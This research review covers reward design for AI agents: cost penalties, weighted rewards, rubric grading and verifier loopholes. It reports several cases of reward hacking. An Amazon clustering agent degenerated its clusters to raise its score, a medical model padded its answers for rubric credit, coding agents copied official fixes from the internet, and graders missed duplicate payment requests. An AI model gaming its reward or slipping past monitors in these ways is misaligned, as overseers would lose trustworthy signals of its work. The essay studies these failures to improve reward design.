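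TestSuiteBench, the 2026 benchmark in which agents write test suites, reports both faults caught and cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest reasoning setting caught more faults than its lowest but cost about five times as much. Both settings can therefore be on the frontier of quality and cost, and the choice between them depends on how much a missed fault would cost.

Whether an agent looks efficient can depend on whether efficiency is measured in steps or dollars. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) tested agents running on GPT-5 mini on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A simple agent solved 57% of them, averaging 15.2 steps and $0.029 per task. Adding a model that scored possible actions cut the steps to 12.2, but the cost rose to $0.053 and the success rate fell to 51%.

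Combining accuracy and length in one score hides a judgement about their relative value, while a plot of the two leaves that judgement to the reader. Two papers, one by Chang and colleagues and one by Li, Chen and colleagues, use a score that adds the percentage saved in length and subtracts a multiple of any percentage lost in accuracy. The multiple is five in the first paper and ten in the second. The conventional penalty that saved 38% of length and lost 7.1% of accuracy would score slightly above zero with a multiple of five and −0.33 with a multiple of ten.

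None of these measures includes the time people spend reading an agent's work. A two-page summary might take 1,300 tokens to write, or about 0.05% of the 2.9 million tokens the untrained 35B model used per task. A token charge large enough to prevent long test runs could therefore have almost no effect on unnecessary documents.

### Checks that matter on hard or high-stakes tasks

The main objection to charging for checks is that agents may drop the ones they need. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, tested this with a translation tool. They trained a small model on questions in 22 languages, some of which it understood poorly, and let it call the translator up to twice per question. On multiple-choice questions, the results were:

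| Training | Well-supported languages: score | Tool use | Poorly supported languages: score | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 0% | 49.3% | 1.4% |
| No charge | 82.3% | 77.2% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| Fixed charge per call | 82.0% | 0.3% | 48.7% | 1.4% |
| Charge only after proven ability | 80.7% | 19.7% | 74.5% | 47.5% |

Tool use is a percentage of the two calls allowed. Without a charge, the model often translated questions it could already answer. The fixed charge stopped this with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also stopped the model from translating questions when it needed to, and its score on those questions fell by 27 points.

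The size of the charge doesn't explain the collapse. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) gives a condition under which answering without a tool earns more reward. If wrong answers carry no extra penalty, this happens when the tool raises the chance of success by less than the charge. In *Translate-R1*, the charge was 0.1 per call and translation raised the success rate by about 0.27, so even two calls would have earned more reward than none, and the model learned a worse policy than the one with the higher reward.

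Jayarao and colleagues blame lucky guesses. A model guessing among four options without the tool will get at least one of eight attempts right 90% of the time. Training then treats the tool as unnecessary, so the model uses it less and has fewer chances to learn that it helps. To prevent this, they apply the charge only if several attempts without the tool succeed. If the threshold were six out of eight, a guesser would reach it only 0.4% of the time, while a model with 90% accuracy would reach it 96% of the time. In the experiment, this rule preserved nearly all the benefit in poorly supported languages and still cut unnecessary calls. It also worked on nine languages that weren't in the training data.

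The evidence from maths is more mixed. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an adaptive length penalty that is larger on easy problems than on hard ones. In tests by Li, Chen and colleagues on the 7-billion-parameter model, that method was less accurate than theirs and produced longer output. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, the target that varied with difficulty also did worse than truncation. Varying the penalty probably matters most when a model can get rewards by guessing, or when it rarely tries the check that would help.

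These adaptive charges adjust for difficulty, which they estimate from the success rate, but ignore the stakes. In the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile if p × d × L > c, difficulty affects p, the chance of a fault, while stakes affect L, the loss from missing it. An agent that almost always succeeds would face the full charge whether it was renaming a file or moving money between accounts.

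Training can also miss the value of a check against rare failures. Suppose a final check prevents a disaster once in 1,000 tasks. A group of eight attempts without the check would include that disaster less than 1% of the time. In nearly all other groups, the check would appear to add work without any benefit. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even a tiny penalty for checking could strongly discourage the check.

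A developer could respond by making rare but serious failures more common in training and subtracting a large amount from the reward for each one. The experiments above give every failed task about the same reward. Users who know that a task has high stakes can set a larger budget, and the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained adjusted how much they used to the stated limit. A larger budget leaves room for the important check, but the agent still has to choose that check over running the same test a tenth time.

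## Rewarding several qualities at once

Penalizing tokens or tool calls discourages surplus work, but an agent doesn't learn from the penalty which work people value. A developer who wants correct code, good tests and useful documents could measure each one and combine the measurements into a multi-objective reward. The effect depends heavily on how the developer combines the measurements.

### Sums, gates and limits

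Suppose a developer gives correctness a weight of 0.6, and the presence of tests and of documents 0.2 each. Let c, t and d stand for the three measures, each either 1 or 0. Common designs include:

weighted sum: 0.6c + 0.2t + 0.2d

gate: c × (0.6 + 0.2t + 0.2d)

constraint: c if the patch stays within a fixed limit, and 0 otherwise

If the limit is two new files, some possible patches earn these rewards:

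| Patch | Sum | Gate | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a test file and a summary | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, nothing added | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Correct, with a test file | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Correct, with a test file and a summary nobody needs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Correct, with four test files and a summary nobody needs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gate stops the wrong patch from earning 0.4 for its tests and summary. But under both the sum and the gate, a correct patch earns 0.2 more if it includes a summary nobody needs. Only the constraint rejects the last patch, from the `kernS` agent. The constraint still allows one needless summary, gives an agent no reason to write a test, and would reject a large feature that needs six new files.

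The sum does the most harm on hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of fixing a bug and only enough steps to attempt the fix or write a summary. The attempt earns 0.12 on average under the sum, while the summary earns 0.2. The summary alone earns nothing under the gate. But the gate gives no signal to an agent that never solves a task, whereas a sum can reward partial progress if its measures capture any.

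With GRPO, a small bonus can have a large effect, just as a tiny penalty for rechecks can. If all four attempts at a task are correct and two earn a bonus for including a summary, training favours the summaries as strongly as it would favour correct patches over wrong ones in a group with two of each. A correctness gate doesn't prevent this, because all four patches pass it.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon in which a weighted sum went wrong. An agent ran experiments to sort millions of books into a hierarchy of clusters. Its score was 0.5 times the average similarity of books within top-level clusters, plus 0.3 and 0.2 times the same measure at the next two levels. The agent raised the score by making the clusters smaller, until many of the deeper ones held a single book and the hierarchy was useless.

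The engineers responded by limiting the number of levels and adding a measure of usability. In 15 runs with over 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for similarity, genre purity and cluster size at the same time. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the goals conflict. That is plausible, but the agent's failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists.

### Training a model on rubrics

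Rubrics can contain dozens of measures, so they are a good test of whether adding measures solves the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. The model only wrote answers and wasn't an agent, but developers also use rubrics to grade agents.

Each question had its own rubric, and training went through these steps:

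1. The model wrote 16 answers to the question.
2. A second model, the grader, marked each criterion in the rubric as met or not met.
3. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria.
4. GRPO compared the 16 rewards and updated the model.

For each subject, the researchers trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other training settings identical. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the results. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the stronger grader agreed on 92% of both.

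The researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit during training. They called a credit incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of incorrect credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, were similar. The original model scored 0.214. Training with the weak grader raised the score to 0.293, but it then fell to 0.277, while training with the stronger grader ended at 0.316. The weak grader's scores kept rising almost to the end, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen no reason to stop training.

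Both graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left a required statement implicit, or merely touched on the right topic. For example, a grader might accept a recommendation that lacked the explanation the criterion required. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both graders.

### When judges without the rubric disagree

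A more accurate grader can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original medical model with answers from the one trained with the stronger grader. The panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when judging without it.

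Without the rubric, the judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that an answer could satisfy by including something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that required it to avoid something, such as a false statement. Over training, the share of "include" criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average length of answers nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

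This resembles the complaint that agents write summary files nobody requested. Adding material was an easy way to earn reward, and the rubrics put little weight on the harm it did.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The judges without the rubric were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so they were not neutral about length. They were also language models, not doctors. On HealthBench's questions, the same trained model's overall rating was only slightly lower than the original's, at 4.41 compared with 4.64.

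The experiment also didn't vary the rubrics, so it can't show that their emphasis on inclusion caused the padding. To test that, the researchers would need to train another model with more weight on what to avoid, as they suggest themselves. The experiment did vary the grader, and it gives some evidence that a weak grader makes answers longer. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak grader and 2.8 times with the stronger one, but the researchers ran each combination only once.

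Other researchers are working on remedies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a grader to observe when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Random removal seems unlikely to fix the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because on average about 90% of the remaining weight would still reward inclusion.

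### What graders of coding agents miss

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares several graders for coding agents by whether they are cheap enough for training, how much of the user's intention they capture, and whether they hold up when a model learns to exploit them. According to the team, most graders do well on two of the three. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges are cheap and cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts capture what users want and are hard to exploit, but they are too expensive to use at scale.

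Tests look only at the finished code, so they can't detect an agent that copied the official fix from the internet. The Qwen team added a monitor that read each trajectory and penalised such shortcuts during training. The results, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, were:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
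| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor was better on test results alone, but worse when the extra measure was included. However, the same monitoring system supplied both the penalty and the final count, so a model that had learned shortcuts the monitor couldn't recognise would appear to have improved. The team tried to limit this by reviewing new trajectories during training and adding any new shortcuts to the monitor.

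For websites, the team first tried judges that read the code and looked at screenshots. Models trained with these judges wrote increasingly long code to raise their scores. The team then built a judge that operates the page. One model plans clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a browser, and another model scores the recording along with the code. Models trained with this judge had higher test scores, and their code length stayed stable. This is fairly direct evidence that a grader can cause overproduction, because the length changed when the team changed the judge.

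Rubrics helped the screenshot judges rank eight models in nearly the same order as people. But those judges matched human verdicts in only 34–41% of about 15,700 comparisons between individual pages. This is worrying for training because GRPO relies on comparisons between individual answers, so a judge that ranks models well on average can still often reward the wrong page.

The team also used developers' reactions to a coding assistant. A language model labelled about 536,000 rounds of conversation by whether the user's reply expressed approval, disapproval or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% positive. The team then trained a model to favour the behaviour users had approved of and avoid what they had rejected. This model solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained only to imitate the same conversations.

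A language-model judge also scored how efficiently the two models worked. On tasks they failed to solve, the model trained on approval and disapproval scored 34.5% higher, which the team attributes partly to fewer pointless retries. On solved tasks, no category of behaviour improved by more than 6.8%. User feedback can therefore discourage some wasted effort without an explicit penalty. It may do less to reduce unnecessary documents, since ignoring an unwanted summary and making the next request would probably count as neutral feedback.

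For whole programs, the team had an agent inspect the code and test it against the specification. More detailed instructions made this grader more accurate up to a point. It picked the best of several programs in 57.9% of cases with an early version of the instructions and in 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth version added long lists of prohibited commands and extra procedures, and accuracy fell to 59.6%. Adding criteria can therefore make a grader less accurate, even before any model tries to exploit it.

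The fourth version was useful for selecting training examples. A model trained on about 9,100 examples that the grader approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark of whole programs, compared with 21.6 for one trained on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples gave 24.8, so more data could make up for the lack of selection.

### Counting the payment requests

Agents can also do everything a task requires and then change something else. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the graders in two benchmarks detect such changes. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena has agents fill in forms and place orders in business software.

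In one AppWorld task, an agent must request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich took a correct run and repeated its last request, so one coworker received two. The grader still passed the run because it matches new requests to the expected ones by recipient and combines requests to the same person into one entry. It therefore finds three correct recipients and doesn't count the requests.

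The repair adds a condition to the existing tests:

number of new requests = number of coworkers who still owe money

The duplicate run has four requests and three debtors, so it fails. In another type of task, the agent adds songs to a queue, and the repaired grader checks that the queue has grown by exactly the requested number.

Abrich edited correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks, three versions each of 16 types. The original graders rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. Of the 48 runs with a repeated action, they rejected nine and passed 39. In 33 of the passes, Abrich's check detected no additional change from the repetition. The other six had real duplicates, all in the payment and song tasks. The repaired graders rejected all six and accepted the six correct runs.

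They also accepted all 13 runs by real agents that the original graders had passed. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked. The new condition counts songs in the queue, so it couldn't detect this.

WorkArena's grader was supposed to detect changes to fields the task didn't mention, but it stored the warning in the web page. Submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the warning. When the grader ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which an extra field had been filled. Checking after every step caught some of these changes, but not an extra text field filled just before submission.

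Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results show which mistakes can pass but not how often agents make them. AppWorld's own baseline results give some reason to think agents do make them, since 29 failed runs made the same payment request twice.

Nobody trained an agent in this study. Abrich points out that three published training methods use a task set that includes the payment task, and that all three would give the duplicate run full reward. As with the `kernS` agent's reruns, the reward neither encourages nor discourages the repetition, so an agent that repeats a request because it isn't sure the first one worked would have no reason to stop.

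The repair works because the right number of requests is known exactly. A grader for code has no such number, since good fixes can differ in size. A limit of one test file would stop the `kernS` agent from adding surplus test files, but it would also prevent useful tests elsewhere.

### Promised rewards and several checks

A developer might instead promise an agent a bonus for good work while it is running. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) argues that this works only if the developer can set the incentive and the agent can observe it, as with a computing budget. The incentive must also depend on verified results, because an agent rewarded for its own claims does best to claim success every time, and it must affect what the agent can do or gain. Su proves that an incentive that never enters the agent's decisions can't change its behaviour. This is nearly true by definition, but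 it gives developers a useful test for a proposed incentive.

Su then ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks. Motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the agent more resources on the hardest type of task raised success from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This second result is weak evidence that agents respond to incentives, because the extra resources could have raised success without the agent working harder to earn them.

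The extra resources weren't always worth the money either. At the normal cost, the agent succeeded 60% of the time, which gives nearly three times as many successes per dollar as full success at 4.8 times the cost. Paying more makes sense if a failure would be expensive.

Prompts can still work, even though motivational wording failed. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write a test file, it nearly always did. An instruction to do something specific is easier to follow than a general encouragement to succeed.

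Su also proves a bound on how much an agent can gain from gaming one check compared with several. The proof applies to the agent in the model, and its practical value depends on whether real checks have different weaknesses. Suppose three checks each catch 70% of false claims. If they fail independently, only 2.7% of false claims get past all three. If they all miss the same claims, the second and third checks add nothing, and 30% get past.

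The rubric experiment suggests that language-model graders may be closer to the second case. The weak and stronger graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though not necessarily on the same answers. A test and a human reviewer probably have less in common than two language models do.

Su's evidence about gaming comes from a simulation, in which the proposed system reduced the gaming rate from 0.333 to 0.115. Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives. The result shows that the system works under the model's assumptions, but real agents may behave differently.

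### When another measure becomes a target

Adding a measure is most likely to help when the easiest way to satisfy it is to do what people want. An agent has to send the right number of payment requests to satisfy the count of them, and it has to build a working page to satisfy the judge that operates the website. A measure of whether a document exists is less likely to help, because an agent can also satisfy it by writing a summary of a broken fix.

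A developer could reward usefulness instead of presence, scoring tests by the planted bugs they catch and documents by how well they help another agent complete a later task. These are better targets, but an agent could still overproduce. If each additional bug caught earns a little more reward, the agent may write hundreds of tests to catch a few unlikely bugs. Adding a limit or a penalty for effort would reduce this.

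Limits are useful here because an agent gains nothing by going further below them, but they can lead it to put the excess somewhere else. An agent that isn't allowed to create new documents could write the same two pages as code comments, and an added limit on comments might then discourage an explanation that the code needs.

The economic argument for weaker incentives suggests giving unreliable measures a small weight. With GRPO, this may fail, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus when every patch in a group is correct. Without that division, reducing the bonus for documents from 0.2 to 0.02 would shrink the advantages in the example with four correct patches from ±0.1 to ±0.01. Correctness, with a weight of 0.6, would give advantages of ±0.3 in a group with two correct and two wrong patches. The bonus would therefore go from having a third of the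 influence of correctness to having a thirtieth.

Sometimes the best weight for a quality is zero. If developers can't tell useful documents from useless ones, they could leave documents out of the reward and rely on each project's instructions. The agent would then have no direct incentive to write padding, but it might also neglect documents that a project requires, a problem METR's reviewers found.

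### Who sets the weights

Weights of 0.6 and 0.2 imply that a document is worth a third as much as a correct fix. Few maintainers would accept that, but the people who choose the weights usually don't have to read the documents themselves. For `kernS`, reviewers spent twelve minutes reading a summary that was expected to save three, so the right weight for that summary would be negative.

Even experts can write unbalanced rubrics. Doctors wrote HealthBench's rubrics, yet 76.1% of the weight is on what an answer should include. It's easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead or waste a reader's time. The Amazon engineers had a better basis for their weights, which reflected how often customers would encounter each level of the hierarchy, but the agent still exploited the score.

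A grader can instead give one overall score, which avoids fixed weights but hides how the grader values each quality. The Qwen team says that its program grader's overall score tracked hidden test results much better than the share of checklist items passed, but in its own figures the overall score was only slightly better with the last two versions of the instructions and was worse with the first three.

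Human reviewers can notice problems that the rubric leaves out, but they can't score every answer. One of the medical training runs produced about a million answers, which would take over 33,000 hours to review at two minutes each. Reviewing 300 answers at each of ten points during training would take about 100 hours, and could reveal that answers were getting longer and less accurate while the reward was still rising. The reviewers should judge at least some of the answers without seeing the rubric, since judges who followed it preferred the model that had learned to pad its answers.
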